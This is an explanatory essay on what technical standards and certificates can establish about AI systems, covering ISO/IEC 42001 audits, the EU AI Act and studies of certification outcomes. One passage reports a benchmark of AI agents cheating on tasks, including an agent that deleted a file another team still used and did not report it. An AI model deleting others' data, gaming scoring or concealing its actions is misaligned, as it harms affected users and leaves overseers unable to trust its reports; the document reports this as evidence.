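# What technical standards can and cannot certify about AI systems

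## What is a technical standard, and what does a certificate state?

A technical standard is a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use. A recognised body approves it after the participants reach consensus. This definition follows ISO/IEC Guide 2 (ISO and IEC, 2004), the field's general vocabulary, which ISO and IEC confirmed as current after a review that ended in February 2026. Under the definition, a standard aims to achieve "the optimum degree of order in a given context". According to a note to the definition, which the Croatian standards body HZN reproduces, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience.

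Some technical standards make technologies work together. Railways need a standard gauge, for example, because a train cannot run on a line that joins tracks of different gauges. Artificial intelligence (AI) has needed rather few standards of this kind, according to Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Much of the work on AI has gone instead into standards that aim to make systems safer or more ethical, or that help companies operate under several countries' rules at once. Some of these are horizontal standards, which apply to AI in general, and others are sectoral standards, which apply to one field of use, such as medicine or driving.

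### Who writes standards, and how

The World Trade Organization formally recognises three international standards bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ISO and IEC have worked on AI standards together since 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has a broader membership, also writes AI standards, some of which compete with the ISO/IEC ones. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are the counterparts of ISO and IEC. Most countries also have a national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in the United Kingdom.

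These national bodies are the members of ISO and IEC. They take part in technical committees, each with its own field, where experts prepare a draft. The national bodies then vote on the draft. Publication as an International Standard requires approval by at least 75% of those voting (ISO and IEC, 2012, foreword), so consensus in this sense does not require unanimity.

Outsiders seldom see the arguments that shape a standard. Most standards bodies are private non-profits made up mainly of industry members, and they charge for membership. They do not usually publish current drafts, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, adds that people with the right technical knowledge usually work in industry. One early text that did become public is ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance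 for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft on how to assess AI systems. It still contains the drafters' notes, one of which records four positions on the proposed label "joint certification", ranging from support to the complaint that the draft gave one existing standard too much prominence. The drafters left the matter for later discussion.

In a finished standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility or capability. A certificate needs requirements to refer to. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers only guidance, so no organisation can be certified to it. ANSI's *It's crystal clear* (2010) was written to stress this point.

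A standard is not legally binding by itself. Many companies adopt one because a large customer demands it, or because a certificate helps them win business. Governments can also refer to a standard in legislation, which makes following it either a legal duty or one accepted way of meeting a duty. Even without such a law, a court may use a standard to help judge whether a company that is being sued behaved reasonably.

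### Four kinds of content

A standard's content matters more for certification than who wrote it. Some standards define vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, gives people who work on AI a common set of terms, including terms for bias and fairness. Others, called management system standards, cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and corrects itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.

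A test method is a procedure for measuring a property, described in enough detail that two laboratories should get comparable results. A threshold is the measured value at which a system counts as good enough. Standards bodies can agree on a test method and leave the threshold open. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a standard on dataset bias could include a metric and a threshold the dataset must meet, or it could only list possible metrics. The institute asks whether even the list might go too far. It describes one European project that was to define characteristics of trustworthy AI with only "example metrics".

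The US rules for child car seats show what a standard looks like when nearly every detail can be specified. *Child restraint systems* (2024), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, runs to over 18,000 words by the Ada Lovelace Institute's count. It is a federal regulation rather than a consensus document, so it falls outside the Guide 2 definition, but its content is that of a very detailed product standard. It begins by defining terms such as "child restraint system", which means any device other than an ordinary seat belt for restraining, seating or positioning a child of up to 36 kilograms in a vehicle or aircraft.

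The standard then sets out the test methods. The weight or height of the children for whom the maker recommends the seat determines which crash dummies the laboratory uses. For example, it tests a seat for children of 10 to 18 kilograms with dummies representing a 12-month-old and a 3-year-old. The laboratory washes the dummies' clothes at 71 to 82 °C and machine-dries them at 49 to 60 °C for 30 minutes. It keeps most types of dummy at 20.6 to 22.2 °C for at least four hours before the test. It presses the dummy into a forward-facing seat with a force of 178 newtons, using a flat square plate of fixed area. If an infant dummy's head will not stay in position in a rear-facing seat, the technician may hold it with a single thickness of masking tape, 6 millimetres wide, across the centre of the face.

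All this care serves a handful of thresholds:

- The head injury criterion, a score that the laboratory calculates from the acceleration of the dummy's head over intervals of up to 36 milliseconds, must not exceed 1,000.
- The acceleration of the chest must not exceed 60 times that of gravity, except for moments that add up to no more than 3 milliseconds.
- In a portable forward-facing seat, the head must not travel more than 720 or 813 millimetres beyond a fixed point on the test bench. The limit depends on the type of seat and how it attaches.

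A seat either meets these numbers or fails, and another laboratory can repeat the tests. The standard could be this exact because the hazard was already familiar when it was written. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that the measures, tests and ways of reducing harm for booster seats are well understood. The standard is still incomplete, since a seat tested with the 10-year-old dummy does not have to meet the head injury limit. The regulator has also replaced the whole text for newer seats, and ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026) reports that updated tests now apply to seats made after 5 December 2026.

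### From a standard to a certificate

Somebody still has to check whether a particular seat or company meets the standard. This is called conformity assessment, which ISO and IEC (2020) define in the standard ISO/IEC 17000 as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in general terms or in detail. Almost anything can be assessed, including a product, process, service, dataset, person or organisation.

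The terms used depend on who does the checking. When a maker assesses its own product and states that it conforms, the statement is called a declaration, or self-declaration. A consultant hired to run an internal audit still counts as the maker, because the maker controls the work. A buyer or regulator can also carry out an assessment, as a party with a user's interest in the result. Certification is a written statement that a named organisation, product or person meets the stated requirements, issued by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what it assesses.

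ISO writes standards but issues no certificates, and it does not allow anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. A company that wants a certificate to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, goes to a certification body, which audits the company and decides whether to issue one. The usual reason to trust a certification body is that another organisation, an accreditation body, has formally recognised it as competent, impartial and consistent in that kind of work. Accreditation bodies cooperate internationally through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which recently took over from two older organisations, one of them the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Accreditation is not compulsory, and a certification body without it may still be reputable, but the customer has less evidence by which to judge it.

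A certificate covers only its stated scope. It provides assurance that the specified requirements have been met, but according to ISO and IEC it is not by itself a legal guarantee. Certifiers repeat some of their checks at intervals, a process called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

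Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ISO and IEC (2015), a certificate demonstrates that the organisation's management system conforms to the requirements, that the organisation has put it into effect, and that the system can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation sets those objectives itself. Some participants in the 2024 working draft on AI objected that a company that sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment may fall short of what other people would accept.

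ISO and the accreditation forum have tried to prevent misunderstanding of what certificates mean. IAF/ISO's *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* says that a certificate to ISO 9001 should give confidence that a company can consistently supply products that meet customers' and legal requirements. The certificate does not imply that the products are superior, or that anyone has certified them. IAF/ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, the equivalent statement for food safety management, warns that a certified company may have to recall food.

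Certifiers of products, processes and services work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The certificate identifies the product, the certification scheme (the rules and procedures for the assessment) and the standard, with its date, that the product meets. Some schemes combine initial tests with an assessment of the factory's quality management and later checks on samples from the production line and the open market. Others consist of type testing alone. For AI, only a system-level standard can support a product certificate, because its requirements apply to a single AI system or product and not to the organisation behind it. A product scheme may also include an audit of the maker's management system, so the two sorts of certification can overlap, but the audit is then part of the evidence about the product, which is still what the certificate refers to.

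The law often determines whether an outsider has to be involved. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the provider has the main duties before sale. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, describes two basic routes for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider either declares conformity itself or goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out the outside checks that product law requires. If the AI is part of a product that already has its own EU safety law, the procedure in that law applies.

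European law also gives some standards legal effect. The AI Act mostly describes what providers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process. The Commission names the legal provisions that need support, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC prepares a draft. An annex maps the draft's requirements to those provisions, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the mapping. National bodies then vote. The legal effect begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that the provider meets the legal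 requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary and the provider must still comply with the law, but the burden of evidence shifts because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the AI Act, which covers quality management. That standard gained this legal effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

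### Which requirements can anyone write for AI?

A certificate can confirm only that a standard's requirements are met. If a standard requires a company to keep a list of risks, even an excellent auditor can confirm only that the list exists and that the company uses it. Certifying how an AI system behaves takes a requirement about its behavior. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, think that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but that there are no agreed measures of bias in data or of the robustness of a model, and no agreed thresholds for either.

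The 2024 working draft lists 25 properties of AI systems that a scheme might assess, including portability, accuracy, truthfulness and safety. The drafters expected the list to shrink, because nobody can assess a property that can't be expressed as specified requirements. A certificate is therefore only as informative as the requirement behind it, and it is still unclear which requirements for AI people can write down and check. A common view is that standards are better suited to assessing how an organisation works than to judging whether its system is safe.

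Technical uncertainty and disagreement about values are two limits repeatedly given as reasons for that answer. Standardisation relies on stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai doubt that AI has enough of them yet. Disagreement about values arises over terms such as the "representativeness" of a dataset, which the Commission included in its request for AI standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether representativeness is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question, and what a committee should do if it is all three.

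## What does an auditor check before certifying a company's AI management system?

An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 checks that it manages its AI work as the standard requires and that its staff follow the company's own rules. The standard sets no level of quality that AI systems must reach, so the auditor does not measure the company's systems against one.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The rules for the audit followed in ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), which adds requirements specific to AI to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review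 Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, lists both sets of requirements side by side.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as in ISO 9001 and in ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) relates this order to the plan-do-check-act cycle, which a company repeats continually. Clauses 4 to 7 roughly cover planning the work, clause 8 carrying it out, clause 9 checking the results and clause 10 correcting what went wrong.

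- Under clause 4, the company describes its circumstances: what its AI systems are for, its role towards each one (as developer or customer, for example), the laws that apply and the people with a stake in the matter. It then decides which of its activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5 is about top management, which must approve an AI policy and provide the resources. It must also assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how well it works.
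- Clause 6 covers planning, including objectives and the assessment of risks and impacts.
- Clause 7 deals with staff and documents. The company has to keep evidence that the people whose work affects its AI are competent.
- Under clause 8, the company puts its plans into operation. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever somebody proposes a significant change or one occurs.
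- Clause 9 requires the company to measure how well the system works, to run internal audits and to have top management review the results.
- Clause 10 applies when the company finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement that it has not met. It must correct the problem, look for the cause, find out whether similar problems exist elsewhere and check that the remedy worked.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) broke these clauses down into single obligations and derived 159 audit questions, all about how the company runs its management system. They point out that a positive answer to every question would not validate the technical safety or security of any system the company operates.

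### Risks, impacts and the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6 contains much of what is specific to AI. The company first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies the risks of its AI systems and assesses how each could affect the company, individuals and society, and how likely that is where likelihood can be meaningfully assessed. It compares the results with its criteria and decides what to do about each risk, choosing measures called controls. Finally, a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

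The related AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, but not for the company itself, when somebody deploys the system, uses it as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way. The guidance mentions effects on a person's legal position and life opportunities, and the particular needs of children, elderly people and workers. The company must write down the result and take it into account in the risk assessment, but it can decide which outsiders may see the result.

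Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, which range from policies and data to suppliers and customers. Most of them require the company to define, document or assess something, and none sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet. One control, for example, requires the company to define its measures for verifying and validating an AI system and to specify criteria for using them. The control on data quality requires the company to define its quality requirements and also to make sure that its data meet them.

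Annex B offers guidance on each control, and one of its examples shows how the company is supposed to find such numbers. A company might choose the F1 score, which combines two measures. For a tool that picks items out of a pile, precision (P) is the share of its picks that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right items that it picks. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and runs from 0 to 1. The company then sets the value it expects its system to reach. According to the guidance, it should consider the advice of experts, what interested parties expect and how well the older, non-AI way of doing the job performs. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore describes a sensible way to choose a threshold, and leaves both the measure and the threshold to the company.

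In the Statement of Applicability, the company lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. It can leave out an Annex A control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it, and it can add controls of its own. The company has to consider the guidance in Annex B but does not have to justify departures from it in the statement. The statement is the central document for the auditor because it links the risks the company has found to the measures it has promised to take.

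### How the audit runs

The company first proposes a scope, which can be narrow. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, confirms that a single department can count as the organisation. A new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show that its procedures and responsibilities exist. However, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company could therefore leave out a whole product, but if it includes the product, it could hardly omit the team that trains the model.

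The company must also tell the certifier in advance if it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then judges whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and some experience auditing other management systems. An auditor with one year of AI work should be able to follow a test report and question the people who wrote it, but may not notice a flaw in the test's design. The team as a whole, however, must know the technologies within the audit's scope.

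To keep the certifier independent, the rules forbid it to advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if they are called something else.

A compulsory annex governs how long the audit takes. The AIQI Consortium lists the size, complexity and maturity of the management system as factors, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds others, such as the number of sites and the risks of the company's products. The certifier can split the hours among a larger team but can't reduce the total.

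The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They write a report of their findings and use it to plan that stage. In stage 2, according to NABCB's checklist, they check whether the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures" and whether the management system works in practice. They must also determine whether the company has identified the controls it needs and achieved the objectives it set for the system.

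Auditors gather evidence mainly by interviewing staff, watching people at work and reading records. They check only a sample, so if a company has completed 60 impact assessments, they might read six. At the closing meeting, they must tell the company that sampling makes their conclusions uncertain, and the audit report must include a disclaimer about this.

If the auditors find a nonconformity, they record which requirement the company has not met and the evidence for it. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, since that would be advice. The company analyses the cause itself and proposes a remedy. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan before issuing a certificate. For a major one, it must verify that the company has fixed the problem. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage before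 recommending certification. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. It does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system, but it always includes the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, any changes, and its response to earlier nonconformities. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the audits.

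### What the certificate may claim

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 identifies the company, its location, the standard, the scope, the dates of validity and the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to give the version of the Statement of Applicability the certifier relied on, and to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

A maker of recruitment software may state that a named certifier has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001 for the design and sale of that software. It must not advertise the software itself as "ISO 42001-certified". The rules that NABCB reproduces ban the certification mark from products, packaging and laboratory test reports. They allow a written statement on packaging only if it names the company, the standard and the certifier, and does not imply that the product is certified. The company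 also must not suggest that the certificate covers activities outside its scope.

The certificate also does not establish that the company obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system can help the company meet its legal duties, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that this is not a legal compliance audit. The EU wanted a different standard partly because its AI Act regulates individual AI systems. The certifier must carry insurance in proportion to the client's turnover. This insurance covers damage from a failure to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC distinguishes from product liability.

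If a product certification scheme also covers the maker's management system, its assessors can accept this certificate as evidence instead of repeating the same checks.

If an outsider asks, the certifier has to disclose whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, with rare exceptions. Almost everything else it learns about its client is confidential. A customer can see that the certificate refers to, say, version 3 of the Statement of Applicability, but has to ask the company for the document itself.

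### An invented example: a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a small company sells software that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them for a vacancy. It tests the software on 1,000 old CVs from sales vacancies at one customer, whose recruiters had shortlisted 100 of the applicants. The software's top 100 contains 60 of those people. Precision and recall are both 0.6, so the F1 score is too. The company has set its minimum at 0.55 because the customer's previous keyword filter scored 0.5.

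The company also sells the software to hospitals. It has no test data on nurses and has recorded this in its risk register. The head of product rated the risk as medium, added a line to the user manual advising customers to check the results, and accepted the residual risk. But the software is nearly useless for nurses. Out of 1,000 applicants, a careful recruiter would shortlist 100. The software's top 100 includes only 15 of them, while a random order would include 10 on average.

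The auditor arrives and asks for the documents.

| Document | What the auditor can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and list of responsibilities | Top management approved the policy, and the head of product answers for the software | Anything about the rankings |
| Risk criteria and risk register | The company identified the risk that the software overlooks good applicants, and a manager accepted what remained of it | How often the software overlooks them |
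| Impact assessment | Staff considered the effects on older applicants and on people with career breaks | Whether those effects occur |
| Statement of Applicability | The company applies 36 of the 38 controls and gives reasons for leaving out two | How well the 36 controls work |
| Data records | The company knows where the CVs came from and who labelled them | Whether the recruiters had shortlisted the right people |
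| Test report | The score of 0.6 is above the company's minimum of 0.55 | How the software ranks anyone but sales staff |
| Monitoring and complaints file | The company repeats its test every three months and has answered both complaints it received | Applicants whom the software wrongly ranked low, since nobody tells them |

The test report comes closest to showing how well the software performs, and it is accurate, but it measures only agreement with one customer's recruiters on one kind of vacancy. The auditor can check that the company ran the test as planned and can watch staff repeat it. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no benchmark for the result and no rule that 0.55 is too low. The company met the objective it set, so the audit finds no nonconformity.

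A sharper auditor might object that the company has not identified the controls it needs, because the guidance in Annex B suggests choosing test data that represent the intended use, which here includes hospitals. The company might respond by testing on nurses' CVs, which would expose the problem, or by writing a longer explanation in the risk register. The auditor may not tell the company which to choose. Competent auditors could reasonably disagree about this case, and the certificate would look the same whether or not anyone had raised the objection.

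A practice can meet a requirement and still be weak. Surve and colleagues illustrated this with an invented operator of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They assessed its management system against their audit questions and found that 89.9% of the entries conformed. They then scored how mature each practice was, for example whether the company monitored it and improved it over time. Only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached their category of high assurance, or between 22.4% and 46.2% when they varied the definition. These percentages depend on how they made up the company, so they are not estimates for real companies.

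### Two models from one developer

Real systems from a single developer can also differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out a task by themselves over many steps) cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that fools the scoring or defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

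The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over the scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal.

One Gemini model behaved fairly well in the test and another cheated more often than not, but their scores are evidence about the management system that the auditors examined only if the certificate's scope includes the development of both models. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, lists Google Cloud among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and describes Google's certification as covering parts of its AI operations. Google DeepMind, however, develops the Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates, and their models took the top seven places in the test, but this is no evidence that certification led to the good results.

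The two Google scores do support the more modest point that a buyer who knew only which company made an agent would have little idea how often it cheats. A company certificate, whatever its scope, could not provide that rate.

### What a certificate shows that a test score does not

Defenders of certification can accept all of this, since they do not need the certificate to describe the product. The think tank CEPA concedes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The certificate is valuable to nervous corporate customers as evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy while rigid laws struggled to keep up with the technology.

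A test score describes one version of a system on the day of the test. It doesn't show who will respond if the next version is worse. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign that responsibility, and the company must keep records that let an auditor trace what happened. Staff need a way to raise concerns, and according to the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it should protect them from reprisals. Users and other outsiders must be able to report harm. These duties matter more for AI than for most products because a system's performance can change when the company retrains it or when the data it receives in use begin to differ from its training data. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with such changes, and it recommends documentation and continuous monitoring in the meantime.

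Some failures also lie outside the system. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi had lost track of where she was and began to pull over while she was still underneath. As Surve and colleagues recount, investigators also found deficiencies in how Cruise communicated internally and reported the incident. Testing the taxi's driving could not have revealed these deficiencies.

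Suppose a hospital using the CV-ranking company's product notices after a year that several excellent nurses ranked near the bottom, and complains. Because the company is certified, it has to investigate the cause, check whether other occupations have the same problem, correct it and record what it did, whereas a company without a management system could apologise and carry on as before. At the next surveillance audit, the certifier has to look at how the company handled complaints. If the company did nothing, it risks being given a nonconformity and eventually losing its certificate.

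This is an advantage over a test score alone, and a customer with a long contract has good reason to value it. But the process begins only when somebody notices the bad rankings, and by then the software has been sorting nurses for a year. Nobody can tell from the text of the standard how often certified companies notice and correct such problems, or whether they do so more often than other companies.

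## Do certified management processes lead to safer outcomes?

Some certified management processes lead to safer outcomes. In the United States, workplaces with a certified safety management system have had fewer injuries than similar workplaces without one, and the certification itself seems to explain part of the difference. Studies of other certificates have found weaker effects or none, and one found that websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than websites without it. Nobody seems to have published a study of outcomes for ISO/IEC 42001, so the evidence comes from older schemes in fields such as factory safety, pollution and medical devices.

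### When it makes sense to regulate management

A regulator that wants less pollution can require every factory to install a particular filter, or it can limit emissions and let each factory decide how to comply. It can also require each factory to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this last approach and examined when it is the best choice.

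If firms are similar and their technology is stable, a regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. If the regulator can measure results easily, it can set a limit on those results. The case for regulating management is strongest when neither condition holds, because a firm then knows much more about its own hazards than an inspector could find out.

In the 1990s, US meat inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but plants must sometimes ship meat before the results arrive. Plants also differed too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to examine every step of its production, identify the points where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and correct any failures. Each plant chose its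 own limits, much as a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

AI appears to fit the theory well because companies use it for very different purposes, the technology changes within months, and many of its harms are hard to measure.

But, as Coglianese and Lazer point out in their conclusion, the conditions that make it hard to prescribe a technology or a result also make it hard to say what good management is. If nobody can measure how safe a product is, it is hard to find out which management practices make it safer.

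The department had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could generally judge only whether the plant followed its plan, because they lacked the expertise to evaluate the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

A firm may see little benefit in writing down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if it would be expensive to fix. The main reason to let a firm write its own plan is that it knows more than the inspectors, but this also allows it to leave things out. Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be slightly more lenient than government inspectors because certifiers want to keep their clients satisfied.

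After the new rules took effect, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common in the department's samples, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, though, and other things changed in those years. The department had also combined the management rules with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* that it checked by testing, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the management plans.

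A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% during the 1990s, which was better than the national average. But many other New England states also did better than average without a comparable law, so comparing Massachusetts with the national average can mislead readers about the law's effect.

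### Better firms, or firms that became better?

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones does not show how much certification improves safety, because firms choose whether to apply. Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified factories have 10. Careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, so the certified factories might have had only 8 injuries if they had never applied. In that case, 2 of the 4 injuries in the gap are a selection effect, a difference that would have existed without certification. The other 2 are a treatment effect, an improvement that certification caused. Researchers have to estimate the 8, because they cannot observe what would have happened in the certified factories without certification.

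A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the whole gap between certified and uncertified firms, and would find the certificate helpful even if certification had never changed anything at any factory. A government considering compulsory certification can count only on the treatment effect, because once every firm has to have the certificate, it no longer distinguishes the careful ones.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, estimated both effects for OHSAS 18001, the workplace health and safety management standard on which today's ISO 45001 is based. They combined confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

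The researchers found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. To estimate the effect of certification itself, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to become certified, then compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if certified workplaces went from 10 injuries to 7 while their matches went from 10 to 9, they would attribute 2 of the 3 avoided injuries to certification. They estimated that certification reduced the total number of injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

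This study is probably the best evidence in favour of certified management systems. It covers two decades, and the injury data did not come from the certifiers. The main doubt is that matching can only account for factors that somebody recorded. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include some of the manager's other improvements.

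An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), found similar results among 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. After certification, the firms' safety, sales growth, productivity and profits improved more than the researchers would have expected without it. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow each other so closely that an error can spread before anyone stops it. This is encouraging for AI, since many AI systems are also complex and tightly coupled.

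However, injuries at work are a favourable case for a management system, because the employer usually hears about a serious injury the same day, knows who was hurt and can look for the cause. The company with the CV-ranking tool in the earlier example gets no such signal about the nurses.

### Accidents and pollution

Results for major accidents are less encouraging. Li, Khanna and Vidovic estimated how third-party certification affected accidents and injuries at US facilities. In one of their models, with 10,315 observations, the estimated effect on accidents was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.15. A positive effect would mean more accidents after certification, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or a small reduction. For injuries, the estimate changed sign between models. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large study can miss a real improvement, and researchers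 who study severe AI failures will have the same difficulty.

Pollution is easier to measure, and researchers have often studied ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets the company choose its level of performance. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did, even after adjusting for past pollution and for the facilities' choice to join. In a 2007 study of 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec, however, Philippe Barla found that plants did not reduce their discharges of solid matter or waste water after certification.

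Both findings could be right, because each company decides what it will improve. A paper mill that chooses to save energy can meet its objectives, keep its certificate and discharge as much dirty water as before. A study that measures only water pollution would find no effect. It is therefore hard to say in general whether such a standard works.

### When less trustworthy firms seek the certificate

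Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A firm with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate than a firm that is already trusted. If the checks are lax, the certificate may attract less trustworthy firms, a problem economists call adverse selection.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this among websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The study covered about half a million of the most visited websites and used ratings of their behaviour from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated system entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

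| SiteAdvisor's rating | Sites with the TRUSTe seal | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

Among the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman also derived a general condition that any certificate has to meet if it is to give people a reason for more confidence:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

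For the seal to signal trustworthiness, trustworthy firms must be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. The table shows that 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so seeing it should have made a visitor more suspicious. The difference persisted when Edelman controlled for site popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

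The reason seems to be weak checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none of them required a member to change anything. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Thorough checking also limited the scheme's size. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

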